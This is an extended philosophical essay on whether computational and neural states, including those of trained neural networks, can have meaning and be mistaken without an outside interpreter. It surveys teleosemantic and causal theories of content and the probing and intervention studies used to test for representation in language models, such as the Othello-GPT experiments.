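Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks that accounts like Piccinini's still rely on an interpreter without acknowledging it. In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026) argues against the view that running the right computation could make a machine conscious, but much of his argument is about what symbols are and where their meaning comes from. He starts with the standard mapping from physical to abstract states and asks where the abstract states are. He holds that an abstract state such as "red" is a concept, and that a concept is a bodily state of a creature that has experienced many red things and extracted what they have in common. An algorithm that sorts images by colour finds only a dense region in a space of numbers. He concludes that the physical states are in the machine, but the concepts and the mapping between them are in a living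 creature, which he calls the mapmaker.

Lerchner then separates two processes that he thinks people confuse. Discretization is a physical process, as when a transistor settles at 5 volts, which keeps out noise. Alphabetization assigns such stable states to a finite set of symbols chosen in advance, such as {0, 1}, so that many slightly different physical states count as the same symbol. A change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real event in the machine but makes no difference to the computation. Lerchner concludes that the computation depends on the mapmaker's rules and not on the physics. He applies this to neural networks too, because the numbers inside them, which people often describe as continuous, come from a finite set of codes.

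His main example is a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. Nothing about the voltages makes one key for interpreting them correct. With one key, the series is a melody. With others, it is the same melody played backwards or a stream of stock prices, and with a finer or coarser set of symbols it might be noise.

Lerchner concludes that experience has to come before computation. Certain physical processes give rise to experience, creatures with experience form concepts, and creatures with concepts assign symbols and build computers. In his view, expecting computation to produce experience is like expecting a map to produce the person who drew it. He calls this mistake the abstraction fallacy.

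He adds that the meaning of a symbol has no causal effect in a computer. A gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, and it would switch the same way if the symbol referred to nothing.

Lerchner does not think sensors help either, for a reason close to the one Searle gave about the robot. A converter turns each sensor's voltage into an integer, but an engineer had to calibrate the converter, so the program still deals only with symbols that someone has already alphabetized. However, Lerchner grants that a body with sensors solves the "referential aspect" of Harnad's symbol grounding problem, and denies only that it gives the symbols an experienced meaning. That is a big concession if the question is about aboutness and not consciousness, because it seems to allow that a robot's symbols could refer to things without anything in the robot experiencing them.

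Lerchner's step from voltages to the mapmaker's rules is weak. If the next transistor responds to 2.0 and 2.1 volts in the same way, the circuit groups them together, and it would still do so if everyone who knew the alphabet died. But the circuit does not determine that one group is called "1", or that the whole series is a melody. Lerchner uses "alphabetization" both for grouping states and for giving the groups a meaning, and his examples support the claim that meaning requires an interpreter much better than the claim that grouping does.

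### Which choices are up to the observer?

Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, make a similar complaint. They too are concerned with consciousness, and they propose two criteria that a computational property must meet if it is to be a candidate for explaining it:

- **System-intrinsic instantiation.** The property must survive relabelling. If someone renames a system's variables without changing how the system behaves, the property must still be there. A triangle has the same angles after someone swaps the x and y axes, but which side of a coin is "heads" is a convention.
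- **Causal-dynamical organisation under intervention.** The system must have several variables that constrain one another, and this organisation must show up in what happens when someone changes them.

A strip of two metals that bends when heated meets the criterion about relabelling, but it has only one relevant variable and so no internal organisation. A table that lists an output for every input doesn't have the right organisation either. A Hopfield network, a simple neural network that settles into stored patterns, meets both criteria. If someone flips one of its units, the network may return to the pattern it was in or move to another, depending on how its units are connected. Nobody supposes that such a network is conscious, and Ma and Kanai offer their criteria only as necessary conditions.

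Ma and Kanai then sort an observer's choices into three tiers. Tier (i) is the choice of labels, such as whether to call a series of voltages a melody or a list of prices. Tier (ii) is the choice of where the system ends, which variables to describe, and which interventions to consider. Tier (iii) is the choice of grain, or how finely to divide the states. Ma and Kanai agree with Lerchner that labels are arbitrary, but they argue that tier (ii) choices can be wrong because those choices lead to predictions. A neuroscientist who has picked the wrong variables will expect effects that do not appear when she stimulates the brain. Calling a voltage "C sharp" rather than "forty dollars" leads to no such predictions. They think the system's own dynamics can determine the grain once the variables and interventions are chosen.

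Shagrir's three-range gate is a good test of this. One measure that Ma and Kanai suggest is effective information, the mutual information between causes and effects when someone sets the causes at random, with every value equally likely. For the gate with three separate ranges, this is 0.99 bits. Merging the middle range with the low one gives AND, and merging it with the high one gives OR. Either merger reduces effective information to 0.81 bits. The measure is therefore highest for the three-way division, which Dewhurst also favoured. It can't be used to choose between AND and OR, for this gate or the simpler one, because relabelling the values can turn an AND gate into an OR gate but never changes the mutual information.

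A defender of Lerchner could say that choosing a set of interventions is another way of choosing an alphabet. Ma and Kanai reply that a set of interventions, unlike an alphabet, can be wrong about a system. This seems right, but they admit that the grain is objective only given well-supported choices in tier (ii), and that different measures may select different grains. *Computation in Context* (2024) defends the intermediate position that systems compute only relative to a labelling scheme, but that there can be good reasons to use one scheme over another.

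Bishop and Nasuto have a different argument that computation still needs a mapmaker. If two machines made of different materials perform the same computation, the computation must be an abstract type that both machines belong to, not either machine itself. Attending to the mechanism narrows down the type, but they think somebody still has to decide which physical systems belong to it. They don't think natural selection can decide this, because it favours mechanisms that help an organism survive, and the same mechanism can fit several incompatible computational descriptions.

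The argument from types would also imply that nothing is a pump until someone has the concept of a pump. Being a pump is a type, since pumps can be made of muscle or steel, yet hearts pumped blood long before anyone had that concept. Bishop and Nasuto's own view, which ties consciousness to metabolism, also relies on a type of organisation that many different organisms share. Their point about incompatible descriptions is stronger, because the same gate really can be described as computing AND or OR. But they concede that the number of consistent descriptions falls as a circuit becomes more complex, and claim only that it never falls to one.

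### Is content any less idle in a brain?

Lerchner's claim that meaning has no causal role in a computer counts against computers only if meaning has one in brains. A neuron fires when the voltage across its membrane crosses a threshold, and it would do so whatever its firing was about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two physically identical systems, one surrounded by water and the other by a different substance that looks just like it. Their internal states therefore have the same immediate effects, even though they stand for different substances. A state that refers to nothing can be just as effective, as when sailors who prayed to Poseidon moved their lips as they would have if he had existed.

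Searle applied the point to brains as well as computers. He said that without an interpreter both contain only patterns, which have no causal powers beyond those of the neurons or circuits. He made an exception for a person who consciously follows rules, as in long division, because there the rules explain what the person does.

Lerchner would presumably say that concepts differ from symbols because concepts are physical states of the organism, whereas a symbol has only the meaning someone assigned to it. He argues that pain must have physical effects, or it could not cause anyone to report it. If he is right, and pain has its effects by being a physical state, then someone who thinks that a computer's states have contents of their own can likewise say that these contents have their effects through the voltages. Lerchner would deny that the computer has any such contents, but that is the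 point at issue, and the observation that gates respond only to voltages does not support his denial.

### A definite computation about nothing in particular

The replies to Putnam and Searle show that a computer differs from a rock in what it computes, regardless of anyone's opinion. But showing that a machine objectively performs a computation does not show that the computation is objectively about anything. Bishop and Nasuto describe a chess program that controls a strip of coloured lamps in an art installation instead of moving pieces. They conclude that there is no fact about what the program is doing apart from how people use it. It would be more accurate to say that the program goes through the same states by the same rules whether it is used for chess or for the lamps, and that these states and rules do not determine whether it is about chess.

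Most defenders of objective computation would agree. Dewhurst expects content to depend on further factors, perhaps including some outside the system, and Ma and Kanai leave open what role the environment plays. If these further factors exist, the choice between the machine and an interpreter is too narrow, because a state's causes, effects and history might all help determine what it is about.

The columns of the cleaning robot's map run from 0 to 7, and three cells record the column. If the cells are low, high and low, they record column 2 for someone who reads high as 1 (010 in binary) and column 5 for someone who reads high as 0 (101). The robot drives to the same place under either reading, so an interpreter can choose what to call the cells' states but not where they send the robot. This does not settle whether the cells are wrong when they send it to an empty corner.

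## What makes a state right or wrong by the system's own standard?

A robot that drives to an empty corner has made a mistake by its owner's standard. A frog that shoots its tongue at a pellet seems to have made a mistake too, but it has no owner, and nobody designed it to catch flies. If a state of the frog really is mistaken, there must be a standard that does not come from an interpreter. Since the 1980s, philosophers have looked for such a standard in the causes of the frog's states and in the history of its species.

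Philosophers like the frog as an example because its way of catching prey is simple, at least in the version they use. When something small and dark moves past, a cell in the frog's retina fires, and the tongue darts to the matching spot. It is hard to say what the firing represents and when it misrepresents.

### Fly, or fly or bee?

Suppose that flies, bees and pellets on a fine wire all make the frog's cell fire, and call the firing R. According to the simplest causal theory, R represents whatever causes it. R then means "fly or bee or pellet", and the frog is right every time, because anything else that triggers R also becomes part of R's meaning. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem in 1984, since the theory gives R a list of alternatives as its meaning where we expected a single thing.

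A causal theory has to explain more than mistakes. Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content*, points out that musing about horses can lead someone to muse about cows. Something other than a cow then causes the thought of cows, but the thought is neither a mistake nor about horses. Every perception also has a chain of causes. The fly reflects light, the light forms a pattern on the retina, and the pattern makes the cell fire, so a causal theory has to explain why R represents the fly and not the light or the pattern.

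Two problems remain if we say that R represents whatever causes it in normal conditions, such as good light and a healthy frog. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, R could still represent the pattern on the retina, because that pattern also causes R in normal conditions. The proposal also doesn't explain why R should keep its meaning when conditions change. If R meant "fly" at noon and "fly or pellet" at dusk, the frog would again never be wrong.

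### Dretske's appeal to functions

Dretske's definition of information did not allow for false information, so he tried to explain error through a state's history. In his 1981 book he proposed that a mental symbol acquires its content during a period of learning. For example, a teacher makes sure that only dogs trigger a pupil's symbol. After the lessons, the symbol means "dog", and the pupil makes a mistake if a fox triggers it.

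Fodor objected that learning has no clear end. He also argued that a fox appearing on the last day of lessons would have triggered the symbol too, so the pupil has apparently learned a symbol for dogs or foxes. If we insist that the symbol means only "dog" because that is what the teacher wanted the pupil to learn, then it gets its meaning from the teacher.

By 1986 Dretske was relying on the kind of function biologists describe. A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helps explain why hearts exist today. A heart that can't pump still has this function, so we can say it is malfunctioning. Theories that explain content by such functions are called teleosemantic. In Dretske's version, a state represents flies if it has the function of indicating flies, which it can have even when it fails to indicate one.

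He then found a problem with his own proposal. Some ocean bacteria that thrive without oxygen contain tiny magnets, which steer them down to oxygen-free sediment. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them up into oxygenated water, which kills them. This counts as a natural mistake only if the function of the tiny magnets is to indicate where there is no oxygen. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have worked perfectly.

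Dretske again answered by requiring learning. If an animal can keep learning new signs of the same thing, there is no fixed list of nearer causes for its state to indicate, so the state must have the function of indicating the thing itself. The philosopher Barry Loewer replied that the list becomes fixed when the animal dies, since it then stops learning. The requirement would also mean that an inborn detector like the frog's could never be wrong. Dretske later dropped learning as a condition for having content, but kept it as a condition for content that explains behaviour.

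The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a further difficulty. Natural selection can favour a detector for indicating flies only if the detector did indicate flies. On Dretske's strict definition, that means the detector's state, R, never occurred without a fly at the time and place of selection. But frogs have presumably always snapped at some things that weren't flies, so their detectors would not have met this condition.

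### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor tried to solve the problem without functions or history. His idea was that mistakes depend on correct uses in a way that correct uses do not depend on mistakes. A fox can make someone think "dog" only because dogs can, whereas dogs could still do so if foxes could not. In his theory, a state R means F if three conditions hold:

1. It is a law that Fs cause R.
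2. If anything that is not an F causes R, its doing so depends on Fs' causing R, and not the other way round.
3. This dependence holds at a single time, so that breaking the link between Fs and R would instantly break all the others.

Fodor's third condition excludes cases like Pavlov's dogs, in which the dependence is historical. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so in the past, but salivating does not mean "food".

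Applied to the frog, Fodor's conditions unexpectedly seem to imply that R means a pattern on the retina rather than flies. Making flies large and pale would break the link between flies and R, but bees would still trigger R. Rewiring the eye to ignore small, dark, moving things would also break the link, but then bees wouldn't trigger R either. The bees' effect therefore doesn't depend on the flies'. Both depend on the effect of small, dark, moving things, so these are a better candidate than flies for what R means. The same reasoning then favors the retinal pattern over small, dark, moving things. If those things began to look different, the old pattern would still trigger R, but if the pattern stopped triggering R, nothing outside the frog would.

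In the case of people, Fodor replied that someone who knows enough about cows can recognise one from almost any sight or smell of it, so there is no definite list of sensory patterns for "cow" to mean. This reply does not help with R, because the frog has no theories about flies and the simplified frog has only one way of detecting them.

Another objection is that electrodes in the brain could presumably trigger almost any state, whether or not dogs or flies could. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* argues that the laws governing actual thinkers have to meet Fodor's conditions, so imagining cases that meet them isn't enough. It is also hard to see why foxes could cause a brain state only because dogs can, unless the state already means "dog". The dependence would then be a result of meaning, but Fodor wanted it to be the source.

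### What feeds the frog and what the frog detects

Ruth Millikan started with the part of the system that uses the state, which she called the consumer, and asked what it needs. The consumer of R is the frog's prey-catching system. It exists today because earlier ones fed frogs, which they did only when R coincided with food. For Millikan, R therefore means that there is frog food at that spot, and it is false when a pellet triggers it.

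This account doesn't require R to have been reliable, only to have coincided with food often enough for the prey-catching system to benefit. In one of Millikan's examples, a beaver splashes its tail to warn others of danger. The splash could mean danger even if most splashes were false alarms, provided that diving for cover the other times saved enough beavers.

The account faces a problem because the frog's meal depended on more than food. The frog also needed oxygen, gravity, an uninfected fly and no crow nearby. Millikan can exclude oxygen and gravity because they do not vary with R. The other two conditions are harder to exclude, and critics say her account implies an absurdly detailed content, "food that is not infected, with no crow about".

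The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented a story to show another consequence of Millikan's account. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. These kimu enjoy the state, so every morning they climb a hill to see something red, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The new state spreads because it saves kimu from snorf, so on Millikan's account it means something like "fewer snorf this way". But a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepted this result, arguing that what a state represents need not be what causes it, since an animal can represent something as food even though it can't see that the thing is nutritious.

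Karen Neander thought that content depends on the detector's job, not the consumer's. Natural selection can only have favoured a detector for sensitivities it had, and the frog's eye was never sensitive to nutrition. It was sensitive to small, dark, moving things, so that is what R represents. In *Seeing Past Causes*, Collier sums up Neander's 2017 version as the claim that a state has the content F if and only if it has the function of being caused by F. The pattern on the retina also causes R, so Neander added a condition to exclude it. If selection favoured responding to one link in a causal chain as a means of responding to another, the state represents the second. The frog's eye responds to the retinal pattern as a means of responding to the moving thing, so R represents the moving thing.

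On this account, a frog that snaps at a pellet has made no perceptual mistake, and the kimu represent red. The account still allows for mistakes. A frog with damage to part of its brain will snap at an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs, and its detector then misrepresents something large as something small.

### Shea's combination

Nicholas Shea joins the two approaches. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, starts with what a system achieves. The outcome must be robust, meaning that the system brings it about from different starting points and in spite of disturbances. There must also be a history that explains why the system produces that outcome, and Shea recognises three kinds:

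- **Selection.** Producing the outcome contributed directly to the evolutionary success of such systems.
- **Learning.** Producing it in the past contributed, through feedback, to the system's present disposition to produce it.
- **Persistence.** The system is an organism, and producing the outcome contributed directly to its staying in existence.

Shea calls such outcomes task functions. He also uses the term for robust outcomes that someone designed a system to produce, but he leaves those out of his explanation of original content.

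The next step is to find out how the system performs its task function. Shea uses a looser notion of information than Dretske's. R carries information about a condition C if C is more likely given R than it would otherwise be, that is, if P(C | R) > P(C). By this measure, R carries information about flies, food, black things and patterns on the retina. R's content is the condition whose correlation with R most directly explains how the frog performs its task function.

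The task function is catching a fly at a particular place. R may correlate most closely with the pattern on the retina, but this correlation helps explain the catch only because the pattern correlates with a fly. Being small and black doesn't explain the catch either, since these properties did not nourish frogs. Shea concludes that R represents a fly, or a flying nutritious object, at that place. He doesn't think there is a fact about which, because the frog's system is too simple to support the distinction.

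A system can also exploit relations other than correlation. Rats have "place cells", each of which fires when the rat is in a certain spot, and cells for neighbouring spots tend to fire together. The rat can use this pattern to work out a short route before it moves. Here the content comes from a correspondence between the relations among the cells and the relations among the places.

The table assumes that bees feed a frog as well as flies do.

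| Account | What R means | Triggered by a bee | Triggered by a pellet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple causal theory | Anything that triggers it | Right | Right |
| Dretske in 1986 | Nothing definite, as the detector is inborn | Neither | Neither |
| Fodor's conditions | Small, dark, moving thing, or a pattern on the retina | Right | Right |
| Millikan | Frog food | Right | Wrong |
| Neander | Small, dark, moving thing | Right | Right |
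| Shea | Fly or flying nutritious object, at a given place | Undecided | Wrong |

Shea and Neander differ partly because they want to explain different things. Neander wants contents that suit the science of how a frog's or toad's brain picks out prey, while Shea wants contents that explain why behaviour succeeds or fails. If a toad moves somewhere full of black specks that are not flies, it will go hungry, and "it took the specks for flies" explains this better than "it correctly detected specks". They disagree about the pellet, but both hold that some of the frog's states are mistaken regardless of anyone's opinion, and this agreement matters more for the question of whether a state can be wrong without an interpreter.

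### How definite does the standard have to be?

Fodor thought that natural selection could not supply a definite standard. If every fly in a frog's pond is a small, dark, moving thing, and every small, dark, moving thing there is a fly, then snapping at one is exactly as useful as snapping at the other. We can describe the function of the frog's detector either way, and content that depends on our choice of description is no better than content assigned by an interpreter.

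The usual reply is that selection is a causal process. Hearts have always thumped as well as pumped, but only the pumping helped their owners survive, so only pumping is their function. This rules out side effects like the thump, but as Neander herself pointed out, it doesn't choose between the steps of a single causal chain. The frog's detector spread because it responded to small, dark, moving things, because responding to them helped the frog catch them, and because catching them fed the frog. Each account in the table needs a further rule to pick one of these steps, and philosophers haven't agreed on the rule.

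Some indeterminacy may do no harm. It would be surprising if a few cells in a frog could distinguish everything that English words can. In people, states have many more roles, which may narrow down what they represent. But even if teleosemantic theories are right about frogs, they don't yet explain what makes someone's thought about spilled coffee true or false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most serious objection to teleosemantics is that it is unclear how it could explain thoughts about democracy, quarks or tomorrow. Shea sets beliefs and conscious states aside, and Egan, in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science*, notes that Neander also limited her theory to simple, non-conceptual cognition.

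### A man without a history

If functions come from history, something without a history has no functions. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a creature that forms by chance as a molecule-for-molecule copy of himself. In the best-known version, the creature, called Swampman, forms when lightning strikes a swamp. Swampman talks and behaves so much like Davidson that friends wouldn't notice the difference. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so according to teleosemantics none of his states is about anything.

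Most people find this hard to believe. Dretske tried to weaken the intuition by imagining that a storm in a junkyard happens to assemble a perfect copy of his old Tercel, except that the needle of its "fuel gauge" never moves. Nobody made the gauge to measure fuel, so there is nothing it is failing to do, even though we would be inclined to call it broken. Millikan and Neander replied that intuitions don't settle what aboutness is, just as they never settled what water is. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but wasn't H₂O would not be water, whatever people called it.

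Shea argues more directly, by comparing two creatures from the swamp. Catcher reliably reaches out and catches moving objects. Misser, just as reliably, reaches slightly to one side, so that the objects glance off the edge of its hand. If we ignore history, nothing about these simple systems makes a catch a success for one and a miss a success for the other. Contents are supposed to explain success and failure, and without history there is neither to explain. Shea rejects using future benefits in place of past ones, because almost any behaviour might turn out to be useful in some circumstances.

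This seems right for a system as simple as Catcher. It is less convincing for Swampman, who would complain when he missed a ball. On Shea's account, Swampman would not lack functions for long, because he could acquire them as soon as he started learning from what he did. Swampman might also be conscious from the first moment, in which case things would seem a certain way to him whatever his history.

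Swampman is relevant to machines because people can copy software exactly. A copy of a trained neural network differs from Swampman because its internal settings result from the original's training. But if a random number generator happened to produce the same settings, the resulting network would have no content according to a teleosemantic theory, even though it would answer every question the same way as the trained network.

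### Is there anything for the frog to get wrong?

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin accept most of the biology but deny that it yields content. They agree that flies cause R, that R triggers the tongue, and that selection favoured R for doing both. But they argue that this explains only why the frog responds to flies as it does, and doesn't show that R has the function of representing things as being a certain way. They call the task of getting from such responses to content the "hard problem of content". They think teleosemantics can't solve it, and that content appears only in creatures with social practices, such as people.

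Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, find two demands in this argument. The first is that a state with content must be capable of being true or false. They accept this demand and argue that Millikan's theory meets it. They agree that correlation alone is not enough, but say her theory relies on a mapping that signals are supposed to follow. Honeybees, for example, dance to show other bees where food is. The dancers and the watchers evolved together, and the watchers do their job only when the dance matches the location of the food. The dance is supposed to match that location, even on days when it doesn't. Shea's work adds support for this reply. A bee may dance at an angle that no bee has used before, so there is no past correlation for that particular dance, yet the mapping still determines where the food should be.

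The other demand is that a state must represent its object under one description and not another, as in the case of Jones and the Mad Strangler. Mann and Pain reply that teleosemantics does not have to meet this demand, because Millikan deals with such puzzles differently.

The reply to the first demand is good. If the dance points to an empty meadow, it fails to match what it was supposed to match, and the bees that follow it go without food. A dance seems to need nothing more than that to count as false. But giving up the second demand means giving up dependence on description, which was one of the features that distinguished thoughts from coffee stains. Frogs and bees may have states that can be wrong but are otherwise quite unlike a person's thoughts.

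Hutto and Myin are also right that "supposed to" is a weak notion here. Defenders of teleosemantics use the phrase only as a description, as a biologist does when saying that a heart is supposed to pump. The frog does not adopt this standard or know about it. The standard is the frog's own only in the sense that it comes from the history of the frog's mechanisms and not from an observer. Some philosophers, including Mark Bickhard, think that this is not enough and that a system must be able to detect its own errors.

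### When the function comes from a designer

Machines usually get their functions from people. For teleosemantics, this makes any resulting content derived, because the theory is meant to explain where aboutness comes from and would be circular if it relied on functions that came from a designer's thoughts. Shea draws this conclusion, giving the example of a robot built to find a power source and use the energy to blow itself up. The robot has a task function, but that function depends on what its designer had in mind.

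If a machine's purpose is not its own, the reason can't be that someone else chose it, although this reason is often given. The frog didn't choose its purposes either; natural selection gave it a detector for prey. If having an outside source were enough to make content derived, all content would be derived.

If a machine's states have only borrowed meaning, as words do, the reason has to be that the machine came from a mind, but it is not obvious why this should matter so much. Suppose a breeder wants pigeons that fly home, and for a hundred generations breeds only from those that do. The breeder's wishes help to explain why the pigeons have states that track the direction of home. It would be strange if those states had only borrowed meaning while those of wild pigeons had meaning of their own. A theory of how meaning first arose cannot appeal to minds, but once minds exist, they might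 help cause new systems whose states have meaning of their own.

One difference between the pigeons and most machines supports Shea, however. Even with a breeder involved, each bird inherited its states because they had worked for its ancestors. In an ordinary programmed machine, a memory cell may have its role only because a programmer decided what it should stand for. Shea notes that content can come directly from such a decision, as in a database whose entries mean what the programmer intends. The standard of error for that database belongs to the programmer, because the programmer could change what counts as an error by deciding that the entries mean something else.

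### When the function comes from training

Neural networks fall between the pigeons and the database. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes their training. A network consists of simple units joined by connections with numerical weights. A loss function measures how badly the network does on each example, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, often over millions of examples. People choose the examples and the loss function, but they do not set the weights by hand or decide what each internal state will stand for.

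Shea's account of learning gives good reason to think that functions acquired in this way could belong to the network. He holds that people can acquire new functions by learning to press a key for points in an experiment, no matter why points have this effect on them. He also discusses animals that researchers train to pick the larger of two collections of objects. The researchers decide what to reward, which is how we know that the animals have learned to track number, but nobody concludes that the animals' sense of number belongs to the researchers.

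The case against rests on Fodor's point about teachers. Suppose engineers train a network to recognise dogs, and every dog in their photographs is standing on grass. The network later labels an empty lawn "dog". The engineers call this an error, but nothing in the training separated dogs from grass, so only their intentions make "dog" the right interpretation. But if the photographs include dogs on carpets and lawns without dogs, the training itself separates the two, and a network that labels a lawn "dog" is failing at something its own history shaped it to do. Where the training never separated two things, the content may be indeterminate, as it is in the frog. Fodor's complaint that learning has no clear end is also less troubling here, since engineers often leave a network's weights fixed after training.

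Another worry is that a network's only function is to reduce its loss. Language models are first trained to predict the next piece of a text, so their states may have no function beyond that. Millière and Buckner call it a fallacy to infer from this training that such models can only predict text, because some abilities, such as translation, may develop as by-products. On a theory based on functions, translating is a function of the network, as pumping is of the heart, if it helped the network predict text during training and this is part of why the weights that produce it are there. If it played no part, it is a side effect like the heart's thump and sets no standard of error. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some language models trained on human feedback have the right kind of history for their states to be about the world.

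The theories also disagree about where a learned function comes from. For Millikan, what an animal learns has a function because natural selection favoured the mechanism that does the learning. A network's training algorithm gets its function from engineers, so on her account the network's functions seem to be derived. Shea holds that learning from feedback can create functions "irrespective of any evolutionary function", so on his view a network could more easily have functions of its own. His view also fits the trained animals better, since their learned habits can succeed or fail even when they are useless for survival. But those animals also want the reward, whereas a network that reduces its loss may not want anything.

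A programmer gave the cleaning robot's six memory cells their role, so when they send the robot to an empty corner, they are wrong by the programmer's standard. If the robot had instead learned by trial and error to use those cells, because using them had brought it to its charger, there would be a good case that they were wrong by the robot's own standard.

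## Does a neural network use the information that researchers can read in it?

Training can give a network's internal states functions of their own, but only if the network uses those states. A researcher who can work out the subject of a sentence from a network's activity knows that the activity carries information about the subject. The network may not use that information, just as a table doesn't use the information in a coffee stain. Neuroscientists who read information from brain activity likewise can't assume that the brain uses it.

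### The experimenter as receiver

Certain cells in the visual cortex fire when an animal sees an edge. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* (de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues, 2016) argues that whether these cells represent edges depends on what the rest of the brain receives from them, not on what an experimenter can infer. If a cell's firing rate never affects anything else in the brain, the rate is not part of how the brain represents edges, however well it predicts them. It could be a by-product, while other areas respond to the exact timing of the spikes or to a pattern across many cells. Researchers can find out by checking how the firing affects the few areas that receive signals from these cells.

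A thermostat is a simpler case. In one design, the heater stays on while current flows through a wire. In another, each pulse of current switches the heater on if it was off and off if it was on. In a third, the heater responds only to the timing of the pulses. An engineer who measures the current but knows nothing about the heater can't tell how the current controls it.

Researchers can decode information from a brain scan that the brain itself may not be able to use. A scan divides the visual cortex into small blocks of about 40,000 neurons, and each block responds slightly more to some line orientations than to others. Kamitani and Tong trained a classifier on many blocks at once and could tell which orientation a person was looking at, but the rest of the brain might have no way of combining those slight biases. Failing to decode information is also weak evidence that it is absent. One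 team could decode the layout of a scene from a certain brain region, but not the kind of scene, and concluded that the region represents only layout. However, a few neurons might have carried the kind of scene without the scanner detecting it.

An encrypted message looks like noise to anyone without the key. Dretske's definition already allows for this by counting the key as part of what the receiver knows, and it is an objective fact that the message carries information relative to that key. De-Wit and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that there is no objective information because a signal informs only a receiver that can decode it. But they are right that carrying information differs from having an effect as information, and that only experiments on effects can establish the second.

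Neuroscientists often say that neurons encode features of the world. *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (Brette, 2018) makes three objections. First, the code usually depends on details of the experiment that the neurons don't carry. Suppose a cell's spike count varies with the direction and loudness of a sound. The experimenter can read the direction from the count only by keeping the loudness fixed, but the sounds an animal hears outside the experiment vary in loudness. Second, a code is informative only to someone who already knows what its terms stand for, whereas a brain has to build that knowledge from relations between what it senses and what it does. Third, spikes are events that have effects at particular moments, and averaging over a trial hides those effects.

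The first two objections also apply to artificial networks. The third is easier to address in them, because researchers can record every part of the network at every step and change any part.

### Probing, erasing and correcting

As a network processes an input, each of its units produces a number, called an activation. A probe is a small, separate classifier that researchers train to predict some feature of the input from these activations. In an intervention, researchers change the activations while the network is running to see whether its output changes.

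*Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the method, warns that it is unclear what a probe's success shows. One reason is that a network computes its activations from the text, so they can't carry more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself. A powerful enough probe could work out the grammar from anything that preserves the words, even if the network had done nothing to extract it.

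The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed three criteria for saying that a network's activations represent a feature:

- **Information.** The activations carry information about the feature.
- **Use.** The network uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation.** The activations can, at least in principle, get the feature wrong.

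Take the feature to be grammatical number. A language model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" should choose "are" and not "is", although the nearest noun is singular. Researchers start by training a probe to tell from the activations whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and then test it on new sentences. If Z is the number of the subject and h stands for the activations, the mutual information between them is H(Z) − H(Z|h). The probe's average error L, measured in bits, cannot be smaller than H(Z|h), so

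I(Z;h) ≥ H(Z) − L

If half of the subjects are singular and half are plural, H(Z) is 1 bit. If a probe's average error is 0.1 bits, the activations carry at least 0.9 bits about the subject's number.

The next step is to erase the information about number and leave everything else alone. Harding requires that the change make every plausible probe for number less certain, while probes for other features give nearly the same answers as before. Otherwise the network might do worse because the change damaged something else, such as its information about which noun is the subject. The network must also do worse in the expected way. Suppose a model gave "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If erasing number moves both to 50%, the model was using number to choose the verb. If the model switches to 99% "was", the change has damaged something, but that isn't evidence that the model was using number.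 Millière and Buckner report experiments of this kind in which erasing information about number impaired a model's choice of verbs.

They also describe how to test for a mistaken state. Suppose the model writes "The keys to the cabinet is", and the probe reads its activations as singular. Researchers shift the activations until the probe reads plural, again leaving other features alone. If the model now writes "are", the singular state probably caused the error.

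These tests are about as good as one could want for the first reading of "for the system", which requires only that the system use the information. They help less with the second reading, which requires a standard of error. Suppose a model writes "the news are bad", its activations read as plural, and shifting them to singular corrects the verb. The natural description is that the state misrepresented "news" as plural, but another is that the state correctly marked the word as "plural or 'news'" and the model made its mistake later, when it chose the verb. The two descriptions agree on every cause and effect, so no intervention can decide between them. The same problem arises with the frog that snaps at both flies and pellets.

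Someone therefore has to say what the state is supposed to track. Harding stipulates the task and explicitly sets aside whether the network has a task of its own. Millière and Buckner look to the history of training, as theories of function do, and say that researchers can test for mistakes only after such a theory has supplied the standard. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a task makes claims about it less general. It also argues that the possibility of misrepresentation doesn't belong on a list of tests for representation, since being right or wrong doesn't by itself explain a system's behaviour. That may be true of a list for working researchers, but a list meant to separate thoughts from mere traces such as coffee stains would lose its hardest test if it left out error.

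### Othello from a list of moves

The best-known experiment of this kind used Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board and turning over each other's discs. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from written lists of moves. Almost every move it predicted was legal. The model may have learned statistical patterns in the lists, or it may have been tracking the state of the board, which was not included in its training data.

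Li and colleagues trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Non-linear probes predicted the board with high accuracy, while linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of the activations, did badly. The team then altered the activations so that the probe decoded a different board from the one the moves had produced. The model's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. Since the list of moves was the same as before, its predictions must have depended on the state that the researchers had changed.

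A year later, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found out why the linear probes had failed. The network records each square as "mine", "yours" or empty, from the point of view of whoever moves next, rather than as black or white. The same activation therefore stands for a black disc on one turn and a white disc on the next, so a linear probe for black would have to reverse its reading every turn. Linear probes trained with the new labels worked well on 1,000 games held out from training, and simply shifting the network's activations along the directions found by the probes was enough to change the predicted moves.

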